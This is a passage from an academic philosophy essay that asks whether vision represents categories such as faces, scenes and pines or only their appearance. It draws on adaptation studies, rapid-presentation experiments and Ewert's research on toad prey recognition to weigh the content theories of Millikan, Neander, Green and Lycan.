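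The claim that the visual system combines social cues very early is also open to question. *A hierarchical model of social perception*, an adaptation study of faces and bodies, gives evidence that people combine facial expression and posture late. Toribio's argument doesn't need early combination, but it does need to assume that people see an emotion rather than a gestalt, which matters more here. Because she sets the gestalt suggestion aside, her argument counts against the view that spectators merely judge that someone is angry, but leaves open whether they see anger or a characteristic arrangement of brows and mouth.

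### Faces as organised wholes

Calzavarini and Voltolini (2022), in *Perception of Faces and Other Progressively Higher-Order Properties*, think people perceive faces because faces are organised wholes. They use a drawing that a viewer can see either as a face from the front or as another face in profile. Only the grouping changes, as with Jagnow's chef and dog, and they think the viewer has to attend to the drawing as a whole to change the grouping.

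They also cite the composite task, in which people try to recognise a familiar person from the top half of a face. People are slower and less accurate when the top half is aligned with the bottom half of someone else's face, apparently because they can't help seeing the two halves as one face. Prosopagnosia fits this account too. One man with the condition complained that the features of a face didn't add up. Expression aftereffects fit it less well, because Butler and colleagues found that they don't require the adapting image to keep the configuration of a whole face, whereas identity aftereffects do.

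In 2026 Voltolini turned this idea into a general criterion. People can perceive a high-level property if and only if it meets two conditions:

- They grasp it immediately. Signs of this include adaptation, speed, the absence of inference and the perceiver's inability to change what she sees at will.
- They grasp it by grouping what they see, with a kind of attention that takes in an object as a whole.

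Voltolini argues that a fluent reader grasps the meanings of words at once but not by perceptual grouping, so the grouping requirement excludes them. It also excludes being a president, which depends on institutions and norms. Faces, expressions, gender and race meet the requirement, and Voltolini conjectures that other candidates will meet it only if they are grouping properties or depend on them. He applies this to causation as well. When a ball seems to push a shadow, people see a "pushing-like organization", although the ball isn't pushing anything.

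The criterion explains why people can fail to see a face in a picture and then suddenly see it. But it supports the rich view less than it seems to. Calzavarini and Voltolini call a property high-level if two things, or two ways of seeing one thing, can differ in it while sharing all their colours and simple shapes. An organised shape is high-level by this definition, but it is also what Jagnow calls a gestalt, and on the sparse view people can see gestalts. Calzavarini and Voltolini say that a trained viewer sees a tree's "pine-like configuration" and not its being a pine. They also say that a rock can have the facial properties they discuss. If so, people perceive a face-like configuration in a face, and faces don't differ from pines in this respect.

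### From expressions to pines and teacups

Adaptation works so well with expressions for good reasons. *Visual adaptation and face perception*, a 2011 review by Webster and MacLeod, points out that expressions are stereotyped arrangements of the face that are largely universal and innate. There are only about six basic ones, so they resemble primary colours more than individual faces do. The visual system could plausibly have mechanisms for them. Mechanisms for teacups or pines are much less likely, since not every culture has teacups and most people never learn to tell pines from other conifers.

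Expressions also depend on visible form far more closely than kinds do. A calm actor can have an angry expression just by arranging his face in the right way, whereas a wax apple with the right shape and colour still isn't an apple. So an angry expression is rather like a greeble, Byrne's example of a category defined only by shape. Even if Block is right about expressions, the visual system may need to represent little more than a complicated gestalt. Representing the emotion behind the expression would go beyond appearances, but the aftereffects don't show that the visual system does this, because people would presumably adapt to an actor's face as readily as to a sincere one.

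Burge thinks vision can't represent natural kinds, because representing them requires the ability to distinguish what a thing looks like from what it is. Experimenters have studied adaptation to natural things other than faces. Smortchkova mentions that viewing a natural or an urban landscape changes how natural later scenes look, and *Adaptation Aftereffects in the Perception of Crabs and Lobsters* extends the method to animals. But crabs and lobsters have different outlines, so an aftereffect between them could come entirely from shape, and Burge's objection applies to them as it does to pianos.

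Better evidence comes from aftereffects between things that don't look alike. Looking at young or old faces changes the age people then see in hands, and looking at bodies changes the gender they see in faces. In one experiment, people who had looked at objects such as lipstick and high heels then saw a face as more masculine. This is hard to explain by low-level adaptation, since a shoe and a jaw have no relevant shape in common. The evidence for expressions is weaker so far. Hearing laughter can make a face look sadder, but Fox and Barton found that neither a picture of a frightened dog nor the word "afraid" changed the expression people saw in a face afterwards.

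An experimenter could try the same thing with pines. A forester would look at pine cones for a minute and then at a silhouette halfway between a pine and a cedar. If the silhouette now looked less like a pine to her, adaptation to its shape couldn't explain the change, because a cone isn't shaped like a tree. She might have shifted her standard for calling something a pine, so the experimenter would have to time her answers as Witthoft and colleagues did. She might also have pictured whole pines while looking at the cones and adapted to the imagined trees. A reviewer of Smortchkova's paper suggested that people who hear a happy voice may imagine a happy face, and Smortchkova proposes testing this on people who can't form mental images. The best subject for the pine experiment would be a forester who can't form them.

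## Recognising a picture shown for a fraction of a second

Philosophers also use speed to distinguish seeing from judging. Working something out usually takes time, so if people know what a picture shows after a glimpse, the categorising may happen in vision. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Mary Potter, who used rapid serial visual presentation, a method in which each picture in a sequence immediately replaces the one before.

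Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, showed people sequences of six colour photographs for 13, 27, 53 or 80 milliseconds each. People had to say whether a sequence included a target picture that matched a given name, such as "traffic jam", "campfire" or "bear catching fish". Three quarters of the sequences contained the target. Half of the 32 volunteers read the name just before the sequence, and the other half read it only after. None of them had seen the photographs before. The target never came first or last, so the pictures on either side of it acted as masks, images that disrupt the processing of whatever appears just before or after them.

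The researchers scored accuracy with d′, which compares how often people say yes when the target is there with how often they say yes when it isn't. Someone who only guesses scores zero. Both groups scored above zero at every duration, although they missed many targets at 13 milliseconds. At that speed, the published statistics imply averages of about 0.7 for people who read the name first and 1.1 for people who read it afterwards, equivalent to roughly 64 and 71 per cent correct for someone with no bias towards yes or no. When another 32 people saw twelve pictures instead of six, the equivalent was about 60 per cent in both groups, which was still better than guessing.

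After each sequence with a target, people chose between two photographs that both fitted the name. In sequences of six pictures, those who had spotted the target chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, while those who had missed it were close to chance. Someone who detected a campfire tended to remember something about that particular campfire. In sequences of twelve pictures at the two shortest durations, people lost these details even when they had reported the target correctly, and kept only the category or some coarse appearance that goes with it.

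Potter and colleagues wanted to know how signals travel through the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition. On some theories, people become conscious of a picture only after later areas have sent signals back to earlier ones, a loop that probably takes at least 50 milliseconds. If detection needed this feedback, it should fail at shorter exposures. But accuracy declined gradually as exposures got shorter, so the researchers concluded that a single forward pass can be enough for detection.

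### Better masks

Photographs can be poor masks. An expanse of plain sky does little to disrupt the part of the target it covers, so the visual system may go on processing that part after the target has gone. Researchers tested this in 2016, with 16 people for each kind of mask. With photographs as masks, people again did better than chance at 13 milliseconds. With overlapping coloured squares, they did no better than chance at 13 milliseconds, and with dense coloured lines, they did no better than chance at 13 or 27 milliseconds. The results for lines at 13 milliseconds favoured pure guessing by about 12 to 1. At 53 milliseconds, people did better than chance with every kind of mask.

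This means that a philosophical argument shouldn't depend on the figure of 13 milliseconds. It doesn't show that recognition needs feedback, because dense lines might interfere with the forward pass itself, or the forward pass might need a longer exposure.

Sörensen, Bohté and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks*, ran a newer version with 36 people and exposures from 13 to 160 milliseconds. People again beat chance at every duration. The surrounding pictures were scenes, so the result confirms Potter's finding but does not answer the objection about masks. The researchers also tested artificial neural networks and found that a network could do the task with a single forward pass. But networks improved with longer exposures, as people did, only if they carried information over from one picture to the next and units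 in the same layer influenced one another. So recognition may not need feedback from later areas, but people probably do more than a single forward pass when they have time.

### How long seeing takes

A short exposure limits how much light from a picture reaches the eye, but the brain can evidently go on processing the picture after several others have replaced it. In *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, researchers recorded the brain activity of 17 people who saw sequences of eleven pictures, each shown for 17 or 34 milliseconds. The researchers could separate an initial sweep of activity through the visual areas from later processing in high-level visual cortex.

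Even shorter exposures are possible without masks. In *Minimal exposure durations reveal visual processing priorities for different stimulus attributes*, Lanfranco, Canales-Johnson and colleagues (2024) showed people a face beside a scrambled version of itself. People began to tell which was the face at exposures of about 2 milliseconds. From 4.4 milliseconds they did better with upright faces than with upside-down ones, a sign of processing specific to faces. They recognised fearful expressions better in upright faces only from 5.3 milliseconds.

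In *The meaningfulness of searching for minimal exposure duration to understand visual perception*, Mamassian and Wexler (2026) object that these figures may have little to do with time. The visual system adds up light over a short window, so within that window a briefer picture looks fainter. Using the same faces, they found that halving the contrast had about the same effect on how strong a face looked as halving its duration. They also point out that a brief visual memory keeps a picture available after it disappears, and that this memory lasts about as long after a very short exposure as after a slightly longer one.

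Lanfranco, Amerio and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to “The meaningfulness of searching for minimal exposure duration”*, agree that changing the duration changes the intensity. But turning a face upside down doesn't change the intensity, and in a new experiment people still detected upright faces better than inverted ones, even though the two looked equal in contrast. They say that the order in which the abilities appear as exposure increases matters, not the durations themselves. That is a good answer, but it also means that nobody can tell from a 2-millisecond exposure whether recognition took 2 milliseconds or 200.

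Measurements of how quickly people respond are more useful for distinguishing perception from thought. Potter and colleagues cite experiments in which brain activity began to distinguish pictures with animals from pictures without them about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared. In another experiment, people's eyes started moving towards a face after as little as 100 milliseconds. These times leave little room for deliberate reasoning, but they don't show whether the brain was responding to a face or to the shape of one.

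### Dogs but not poodles

Speed matters to philosophers partly because of Fodor's idea of a fast visual module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists "shallow" outputs among the nine features that Fodor thought modules typically have. An output is shallow if the module can produce it without drawing on everything else the person knows. A visual module with shallow outputs could hardly identify an object as a proton trace or a forged banknote.

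Perception might still represent some categories. The same animal is a poodle, a dog, a mammal and a physical object, but people normally call it a dog, and children learn that word before the others. Psychologists call "dog" a basic-level category. Fodor (1983), in *Modularity of Mind*, suggests that a visual module could classify things at this level because members of a basic-level category tend to look alike. Dogs have a typical shape, but mammals as a group don't, so a module that works from shape alone could classify something as a dog, while classifying it as a mammal would require thought.

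If a module can output "dog" only because dogs have a typical shape, a defender of the sparse view can say that the module outputs the shape and that thought supplies the category. Fodor gives a reason to think that a module could detect dogs, but we need more evidence to show that it labels them as dogs.

Eric Mandelbaum thinks that rapid recognition is evidence that perception represents categories. In *Seeing and Conceptualizing* (2018), he argues that perception is modular, that its modularity distinguishes it from thought, and that it outputs basic-level concepts. People in Potter's experiments could match a picture to a name that they read only after seeing the picture. To do this, they needed something they could compare with the meaning of a phrase such as "traffic jam", and a concept is the obvious candidate. The exposure seems too short for thought to have contributed, so Mandelbaum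 concludes that vision itself must have produced the concept.

Potter has drawn a similar conclusion. PsyPost's *In the blink of an eye* quotes her as saying that "what vision does is find concepts". The experiments show that people find concepts at some point, but not when. The name appeared 200 milliseconds after the last picture, and people could take as long as they liked to answer. They might have kept a rough impression of each picture and classified it before answering. Potter and colleagues think the pictures reached a conceptual level during the sequence, because people who missed a target also couldn't recognise it afterwards. But the same would happen if some of the pictures had left no usable impression of any kind.

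Basic-level categories such as "dog" aren't always recognised first. *The Dynamics of Categorization* (Mack and Palmeri, 2015) describes how people in normal viewing identify something as a dog faster than as an animal, but with exposures under 30 milliseconds the order reverses. If vision's earliest output were always a basic category, people should be faster to identify a dog in both cases. Mandelbaum could reply that the order of people's answers depends on the decision as well as on what vision delivers. That's possible, but it also weakens his own use of fast answers as evidence.

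We also don't know that recognising a scene is mandatory. According to *Attention in natural scenes*, a demanding second task hardly impairs rapid scene recognition. But *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes* reports that a brain response linked to a scene's meaning is suppressed during the "attentional blink". This is the short period after people spot one target in a rapid sequence, when they tend to miss another. If a module always delivered the category, we might expect the response to persist, although it may reflect a later use of the category.

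### The look of a place

Many of Potter's targets were whole scenes, and researchers have a well-developed account of how vision could recognise scenes quickly from their appearance. They define the gist of a scene as what someone takes in at a glance. *Attention in natural scenes* warns that, under this definition, it is circular to claim that people perceive gist quickly. Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba avoided this problem in 2001 by specifying which image measurements the visual system might use.

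Their program doesn't look for objects. It measures how much contrast the image contains at each orientation and scale, and roughly where. A tall building produces many strong vertical edges, for example, and a calm sea produces a few long horizontal ones. The program then uses these measurements to estimate more general properties. If the measurements are v₁, v₂ and so on, the estimate for a property is a weighted sum:

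w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

The program learns the weights from pictures that people have ranked for that property. Oliva and Torralba used five properties, which they collectively call the spatial envelope. Openness is high when the horizon is visible and little blocks the view. Expansion is high when lines converge in the distance, as along a street. Roughness depends on how complex the surfaces are, and ruggedness on how far the ground departs from the horizontal, as in mountains. Naturalness is low when long straight edges dominate the image.

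Places of the same kind usually get similar scores. Coasts are open and smooth, while forests are enclosed and rough. A program can therefore classify a new picture fairly well by finding the known pictures with the closest scores. The program measures even "naturalness", which may sound like a category, entirely by edges, so it would score the forest-like street in Bayne's Twin Earth example as natural. A defender of the sparse view would expect this method of sorting scenes to succeed.

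McClelland (2021), in *Seeing the forest for the trees*, uses scenes to argue for the rich view of experience. He thinks people can see a place as a forest, a beach or a kitchen, and his main evidence that this is perception is its speed. He cites an experiment by Greene and Oliva in which the exposure people needed to classify scenes with 75 per cent accuracy ranged from 30 milliseconds for forests to 67 milliseconds for rivers. He also cites evidence that people don't infer the kind of place from the objects in it, and that some brain areas respond selectively to scenes.

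McClelland admits that some thinking is very fast, so speed alone can't show that a process is perceptual. He also notes that vision scientists assume rather than argue that people perceive kinds of scene. An argument is needed because a visual system could be fast, respond selectively to scenes and ignore individual objects while representing only the layout and texture captured by the spatial envelope. Greene and Oliva's other results fit this possibility, because people could judge whether a place was open or easy to walk through at shorter exposures than they needed to tell a mountain from a lake.

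The spatial envelope is less able to explain how people recognise some of Potter's targets, because it isn't obvious how the overall layout of an image could reveal that a bear is catching a fish or that children are holding hands. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* describes a later experiment by Hagmann and Potter in which people could not reliably detect pictures that contained only low spatial frequencies, the broadest variations of light and dark, even when shown for 80 milliseconds. This is evidence against the idea that a very coarse outline is enough, but it doesn't refute Oliva and Torralba, whose program also uses fine texture and records only its position coarsely.

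Potter's photographs also differed widely from one another, so a person looking for a bear catching a fish may have needed only a hint of brown fur and water to say yes. A better test would mix the target with pictures that have the same spatial envelope, such as a bear drinking and a dog in a stream. If people still found the right picture at 53 milliseconds with good masks, layout and texture could not explain their success, though the shapes of the animals still might.

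All this concerns what the visual system represents. To reach a conclusion about experience, McClelland uses phenomenal contrast arguments like Siegel's about the woodcutter, but with places instead of trees. He argues that neither thoughts nor shifts of attention can explain the contrasts. The spatial envelope can't easily explain them either if the image stays the same, since the measurements then stay the same too. A defender of the sparse view would have to say that the person comes to group the surfaces differently or to see a different layout in depth. That is plausible for someone who suddenly makes sense of a confusing photograph. It is less plausible for someone who already sees the layout clearly and then realises that the place is a car park, though in that case it is also less plausible that her visual experience changes at all.

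### Categories without concepts

Even if vision sorts things into categories, those categories may not be concepts. Someone with the concept of a dog can use it in thought, for example to wonder whether dogs dream. A perceptual category is a grouping that the perceptual system makes and might use only in perception.

Block argues in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) that perception can sort things into categories without concepts. Part of his evidence comes from infants. Experimenters show a baby the same colour until she loses interest, and then show her a new one. If the first colour was blue, babies a few months old look longer at a green than at another blue, even when the two changes are equally large. Yet until late in their first year, babies don't normally use colour to work out how many objects there are. If a green ball goes behind a narrow screen and a red one comes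 out, they don't seem to realise there must be two balls. Block concludes that babies perceive colours in categories before they have concepts of colour.

The conclusion isn't certain, because babies might have colour concepts and fail to apply them to this problem. If Block is right, the babies' colour perception shows that a perceptual category doesn't have to be a concept. But colours are appearance properties, so the result leaves open whether anyone can perceive a dog as a dog without a concept. Mandelbaum can also accept it, because he claims only that some of vision's outputs are conceptual.

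Block also points out that people can see a thing as brown or see it as green, but can't see it as brown-or-green, although they can easily think that it is one or the other. If perception used the same concepts as thought, we might expect it to combine them in the same ways. Mandelbaum replies that vision may contain the concepts but lack the processes that would combine them. This seems fair, since a calculator that can only add still uses the same numbers as one that can also divide.

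Other philosophers, such as Gauker (2017) in *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as*, explain seeing-as by similarity. Gauker doubts that perceptions contain concepts, and treats a perception as a position in a space where similar things are close together. Someone can then see an ambiguous figure as a duck or as a rabbit without using the concept of either. Seeing a category therefore seems rather like seeing a gestalt, so a defender of the sparse view could accept much of his account.

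Berger and Rosenthal account for perception by combining sensory qualities with ordinary concepts, and they think no special kind of perceptual content is needed. On their account, a sensory or "mental" quality is whatever in a person's mind lets her tell one shade, shape or sound from another, and they identify each quality by its place in a space of such differences. They think mental qualities can also occur unconsciously, so their account applies to what people perceive without noticing as well as to conscious experience.

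Berger and Rosenthal's account easily fits the findings about babies, because it doesn't require concepts for seeing colours. It has more difficulty explaining why perception is independent of belief. If seeing a dog involves the concept of a dog, we might expect what people know about dogs to affect how things look more than it does. Berger and Rosenthal reply that mental qualities also represent, so they can influence which concepts a person applies. This would explain why a lifelike toy still looks like a dog to someone who knows it is a toy, because its appearance keeps calling up the concept. But this seems similar to the sparse view's explanation, in which someone sees a shape and automatically judges it to be a dog. Berger and Rosenthal count the result as perception, while Byrne would count part of it as belief. They may agree about the steps and disagree only about where perception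 ends and belief begins.

Sacchi discusses an argument by Michelle Montague, who agrees that people perceive categories but denies that this can be purely sensory. Montague claims that representing a category requires using a concept, and that using a concept always brings the distinctive feel of thinking. If she is right, then whenever someone perceives a poppy as a poppy, rather than just seeing its red colour, the experience feels partly cognitive.

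Sacchi replies that someone who thinks the experience is purely sensory doesn't have to accept these assumptions. They could reject the first by saying that the extra requirement is only an ability to recognise poppies, which might depend on one of Block's perceptual categories. Or they could accept that recognising poppies requires a concept but deny that using it adds any feel of its own. The concept might change how the petals and stem look without producing any experience of thinking. The first reply needs evidence of perceptual categories for kinds of thing, which the experiments on infants and colour don't provide. The second is easier to defend, because Prinz and others already doubt that thoughts have a feel of their own.

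Rapid presentation is unlikely to settle which of these accounts is right. An adult has used the concept of a dog many thousands of times, and it may come to mind as quickly as any perceptual category. If it does, she would answer just as fast whether her visual system classified the picture as a dog or represented only the dog's shape, to which she then applied the concept.

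## The toad and its prey

A toad presumably doesn't reflect on what it sees before it snaps, so its visual system's contribution should be easier to identify than a person's. When a worm crawls past, a hungry toad turns towards it, approaches and tries to catch it. The toad's visual system might represent the worm as prey, as food, or just as a small, elongated, moving thing. Nobody knows whether toads have conscious visual experiences, but the experiments on them don't depend on the answer.

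### Strips of cardboard

In the early 1960s, the neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert began studying how toads catch prey. He and his colleagues moved small dark pieces of cardboard past a toad at a constant speed and counted how often it responded. When they lengthened a small square in the direction of movement, so that it travelled like a worm, the toads tried to catch it more often, up to a limit, but they tried less often when it was lengthened at right angles to the movement. Large moving squares made them crouch or turn away, as they do from predators. A toad will go after a strip that moves along its long axis and ignore the same strip moving crosswise, whichever way the strip crosses its view.

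Otto-Joachim Grüsser showed that no type of cell carrying signals out of a frog's or toad's eye responds only to prey, although researchers in the 1950s had suggested that some cells in a frog's retina were "bug detectors". Selectivity for prey appears further on, in a part of the midbrain called the optic tectum. Cells there called T5.2 cells fire strongly when a strip moves lengthwise and weakly when it moves crosswise. Ewert attributes this difference to cells in a neighbouring region, the pretectum, which respond to length across the direction of movement and inhibit the T5.2 cells.

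His group also recorded from T5.2 cells while toads moved about freely. A cell fired a strong burst just before the toad turned towards a strip of 2.5 by 20 millimetres moving lengthwise. It hardly fired when the strip moved crosswise, and the toad stayed where it was. After the researchers damaged the pretectum on the same side of the brain, the cell fired strongly at the crosswise strip, and the toad turned towards that too. This is better evidence than a match between firing and behaviour alone, because one injury changed both.

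*Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads* reports that the cells' firing depends on the toad's motivation and attention as well as on what is in front of it, and that the cells barely respond in a toad that has eaten its fill. Ewert thinks that several types of cell together determine what the toad does. But we can simplify, as philosophers usually do, by asking only what the firing of the T5.2 cells represents.

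### What a theory of content has to explain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street as a cat. Her brain state is aimed at the newspaper, but its content is a cat, so she is wrong. In Ewert's experiment, the state is the firing of the cells, and it is aimed at the cardboard. The toad's visual system has made a mistake if the content of that state is prey, but is right if the content is a small, elongated, moving thing.

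A theory of content explains why a state represents what it does. It can't appeal to what the state means, since that is what it has to explain. It also has to allow for error, because a state that was correct whenever it occurred would hardly represent anything.

Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, adds that a theory should not imply that we are radically wrong about the contents of our own mental states or other people's. This requirement rules out some bad theories of human thought, but it is less useful with toads. People may find it natural to say that a toad takes the cardboard for a worm, but the toad can't confirm this, and it would behave the same way if it represented only the shape and movement.

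### What the firing indicates

The simplest theories appeal to information. Ryder explains that one fact carries information about another if it guarantees it or makes it probable. For example, the height of the alcohol in a thermometer carries information about the temperature. On an informational account, a state represents what it reliably indicates. Fred Dretske's 1981 version of the idea required a guarantee, so a state carries the information that C is present only if

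P(C is present, given the state) = 1.

The firing of T5.2 cells doesn't guarantee that a worm is present, because cardboard can cause it. At most, it guarantees that there is a worm, or a strip of cardboard moving lengthwise, or a crosswise strip and a damaged pretectum, and so on. If the content includes all of these alternatives, no firing could ever be an error, and the toad is right both about the cardboard and when it turns towards the crosswise strip after the injury.

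Under a weaker rule, a state represents whatever it is most correlated with. The firing is probably more closely correlated with worm-like movement than with prey, since decoys also move like worms. If so, firing in response to the lengthwise cardboard is not an error, but firing in response to the crosswise strip after the injury is. But these correlations depend on where the toad lives. In a meadow, the firing usually happens when prey is near, whereas in Ewert's laboratory it would often have happened when only cardboard was. Ryder also points out that the best correlation may be with something absurdly specific, such as a worm at close range in good light.

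Dretske's own solution was to keep the guarantee but make it depend on certain conditions. A thermometer's reading guarantees the temperature as long as its glass has no hole in it. Similarly, we could say the firing guarantees a worm-like thing as long as the toad's pretectum is intact. But if we also required that nobody is moving cardboard around, the firing would come much closer to guaranteeing prey, and the decoy would count as an error. Ryder objects that we seem to need to know what a state represents before we can choose the right conditions, and the toad is a good example.

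The firing also indicates a pattern of light on the toad's retina, but experiments on size give us a reason to think that it represents an object. The retinal cells' response depends on the size of an object's image, whereas in freely moving toads the tectal cells' response depends on the object's actual size. These experiments don't show whether the firing represents what kind of object is present or only how the object looks and moves.

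### Millikan and the use of the signal

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both try to explain error through biological function. Like most philosophers with similar theories, they favour the view that a part's function is what earlier parts of its type did that led natural selection to preserve them. No one has to have intended it. A diseased pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it no longer secretes any. If functions can go unfulfilled, perhaps they can also explain how a state can be wrong.

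On Millikan's account, roughly, a state represents the condition that has to hold for the systems that use it to perform their function in the normal way. When T5.2 cells fire, the systems that use the signal make the toad turn and snap. Their function is to get the toad fed, and they normally succeed only if the thing in front of it is food, so the firing represents food. A theory of this kind gives the signal a content along the lines of "This is food", according to a discussion of the similar case of a frog in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

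On this account, the toad's response to the cardboard strip is an error even though every cell in its visual system is working properly. Such errors need not be rare. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, mention leaves moving in the wind and objects floating on water as things a toad may approach by mistake, and suggest that habituation (a gradual loss of response to something repeated) stops it from approaching them repeatedly. Millikan can accept frequent errors because a toad loses very little by snapping at a leaf but loses a meal by missing a worm, so a signal that was often wrong could still have helped its ancestors survive.

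It is less clear how much Millikan's rule puts into the content. Snapping benefits a toad only if the food isn't poisonous and no predator is waiting beside it. If the content is whatever has to be true for the behaviour to succeed, we need a reason to include food but leave out these other conditions. Millikan's restriction to the normal way the behaviour succeeds is supposed to provide one, but people can still dispute which conditions belong to the content and which are background.

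### Neander and the cause of the signal

In *A Mark of the Mental*, Neander (2017) explains what a signal represents by looking at the visual system that produces it, not the systems that use it. On her account, a state represents C if the system that produces it has the function of producing it in response to C. She thinks the function of T5.2 cells is to fire in response to things that look and move in a certain way. The review *Karen Neander’s A Mark of the Mental* describes what the cells represent as something small, dark and moving. Ewert's experiments suggest adding that the thing is longer in the direction it moves.

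On Neander's account, then, the toad that snaps at cardboard has not misrepresented anything, because its visual system was supposed to respond to worm-like things and did. It makes an error when the cells fire at a crosswise strip after the injury, because they don't have the function of responding to such strips. Millikan's and Neander's accounts also disagree about a case that Ewert's group did not test, in which an injured toad catches a worm that drifts past sideways. On Millikan's account the firing is correct because the worm is food, but on Neander's it is wrong because the worm isn't moving in a worm-like way.

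| What the cells fire at | Strict information | Millikan | Neander |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worm moving lengthwise | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Cardboard moving lengthwise | Correct | Error | Correct |
| Cardboard moving crosswise, after the injury | Correct | Error | Error |
| A worm moving crosswise, after the injury | Correct | Correct | Error |

Neander favors the appearance view because of how neuroscientists explain vision. She thinks that a perceptual state must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents, and that the visual system must be able to extract that content from what reaches the retina. Ewert's explanation of how the toad recognizes prey fits these requirements well. The toad's brain compares an object's length along its path with its length across it, but nothing in its visual system measures how nutritious the object is.

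It may still seem odd that a toad that has just snapped up a piece of cardboard has seen everything correctly. Byrne says something similar about the visitor and the wax apple, but the visitor then forms a false belief. If toads have no beliefs, then on Neander's account nothing in the toad is false. Its snap has failed, but an action can fail without misrepresenting anything. I think this counts slightly against her account, but only slightly, since we could say that the toad acts on a look that is usually a good sign of food.

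A more serious objection is that natural selection preserved these cells only because the worm-like things they responded to were usually food. We might therefore say that their function is to respond to food. Neander needs a reason to say that their function is to respond to a worm-like appearance instead.

### Green's test

Green (2017), in *Psychosemantics and the Rich/Thin Debate*, considers what theories of content imply for the dispute between the sparse and rich views ("psychosemantics" is another name for such theories). Green sets out a test that Neander could use to choose between two properties of the same object, C and Q. It consists of two questions:

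- Would the state still have occurred if the object had been C but not Q?
- Would the state have failed to occur if the object had been Q but not C?

If the answer to both is yes, C "screens off" Q, and the state represents C.

The toad's cells fire at cardboard that moves like a worm, even though cardboard isn't prey. They would presumably stay quiet if a real worm, which is prey, moved crosswise to its length. The firing therefore represents worm-like movement rather than prey.

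The test seems to favour the sparse view in people as well. A perfect plastic pine would produce the same state in the woodcutter's visual system as a real one, and a pine that looked like a lamp post would not. If a category has a typical look, we should expect the visual state to depend on the look, with the category making no further difference. Millikan's account supports the opposing view, because an animal usually benefits from its behaviour when the object is food, a mate or a predator, and not just because it is dark or elongated. Choosing a theory of content could therefore settle what visual systems represent, but that choice is at least as controversial as the dispute about perception.

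The test is less favourable to the sparse view when the members of a category look different from one another. Suppose a state occurs in response to poodles, bulldogs and greyhounds. Neither being a dog nor having a particular outline screens off the other, because a dog with a different outline would also have produced the state, and so would a toy with the right outline. To defend the sparse view, one has to either find a gestalt that all these dogs share or claim that the state represents a long list of alternative shapes.

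The list looks like cheating. Ryder reports that Fodor rejects such open-ended lists in a related argument because they can't figure in laws of nature. But Ryder thinks Fodor's reply works only for states such as beliefs, which almost any evidence could produce, and not for a fixed perceptual process. So the sparse view might hold even here. Still, toads seem an unusually good case for it, because a simple relation between shape and movement explains so much of what they do.

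### Lycan's two layers

We could also give the signal both contents by changing Neander's rule so that a state represents any property it has the function of varying with, whether or not that property causes the state. T5.2 cells have arguably been useful because their firing varied both with worm-like movement and with the presence of prey. Under the changed rule, a toad looking at cardboard correctly represents how it looks and moves but wrongly represents it as prey.

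According to William Lycan's Layering Thesis, an experience can represent one thing by representing something more basic, and the two contents might be related in this way. Lycan first proposed the thesis to answer a puzzle from Christopher Peacocke. A nearby tree seems to take up more of the visual field than a distant one of the same size, which is hard to explain if experience represents only the sizes of the trees. Lycan replied that experience represents the trees and their sizes by representing something else, which he now thinks may be how the trees appear from where the viewer is. He thinks smell works similarly, because people smell a rose by smelling the odour it gives off. An experience can also represent a pine by representing an array of colours and shapes.

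Lycan also has to show that the second content belongs to perception and not to a judgement based on it. He thinks the transition between the two is gradual. A small visual module is at the centre, surrounded by layers that are increasingly open to background information. He lists 13 typical features of perception, and counts a content as perceptual if it has more of these than of the typical features of thought. With these two ideas, Lycan hopes to avoid taking sides between the sparse and rich views.

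Louise Richardson asks in *Lycan's Layering Thesis* whether Lycan succeeds. If vision represents pines, the rich view is true, even if vision represents them by way of shapes. Lycan might say that he has conceded something to the sparse view by making the representation of pines depend on the representation of shapes. But he leaves room for possible exceptions, such as chicken-sexers, who can allegedly tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. He could say that only the contents of the central module are really perceptual, but then he would be accepting the sparse view. Richardson prefers to read him as giving the central module no special status, which makes his view a version of the rich one.

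Richardson seems to be right. The Layering Thesis explains how a state could represent a category and an appearance at once, but not which states do. Lycan's 13 features might show that the firing of the toad's T5.2 cells is perceptual, but few people would deny that. To find out whether the firing has a second layer, we would still have to choose between theories such as Neander's and Millikan's.

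### When the kind and the look go together

In a toad's normal surroundings, things that move like worms are usually prey. So, as with teacups and their gestalt, we can't tell from the toad's success alone whether it represents prey or wormlike motion. A cardboard strip can move like a worm without being prey, but Millikan and Neander can agree about everything that happens when a toad sees one. They disagree only about whether the toad's neurons made a mistake in firing, and more experiments with strips won't resolve that.

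If someone repeatedly feeds a toad mealworms by hand, it comes to treat the hand, and other large moving things, as prey. Damage to part of the forebrain restores its original preferences. Millikan can say that the signal meant food all along and that the toad has learned a new sign of food. Neander could say that conditioning is a further process of selection, as some philosophers think, and that it has given the cells the function of responding to a wider range of shapes. Otherwise, she would have to call their firing at a hand an error.

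Millikan's description seems more natural here, since the toad learned to go after hands only because they came with food. But Neander can accept that food explains why the toad's responses changed without accepting that the toad represents food. Knowing which looks set off the signal is more useful for predicting what a toad will snap at next, but we have to mention food to explain why snapping has kept toads alive. Whether the signal represents prey or an appearance depends on which of these explanations should determine its content, and the facts about toads don't seem to settle which.

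The same choice arises for people and for image classifiers trained on labelled pictures. Suppose the woodcutter's employer pays him only for real pines, and one day he takes his axe to a plastic one. If the content of his recognition depends on what it is used for, and learning can establish that use, his visual system may have misrepresented the plastic tree as a pine. If the content is the look his visual system learned to respond to, he saw the tree accurately and only his belief about it was wrong.

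## A mug shaped like a cow

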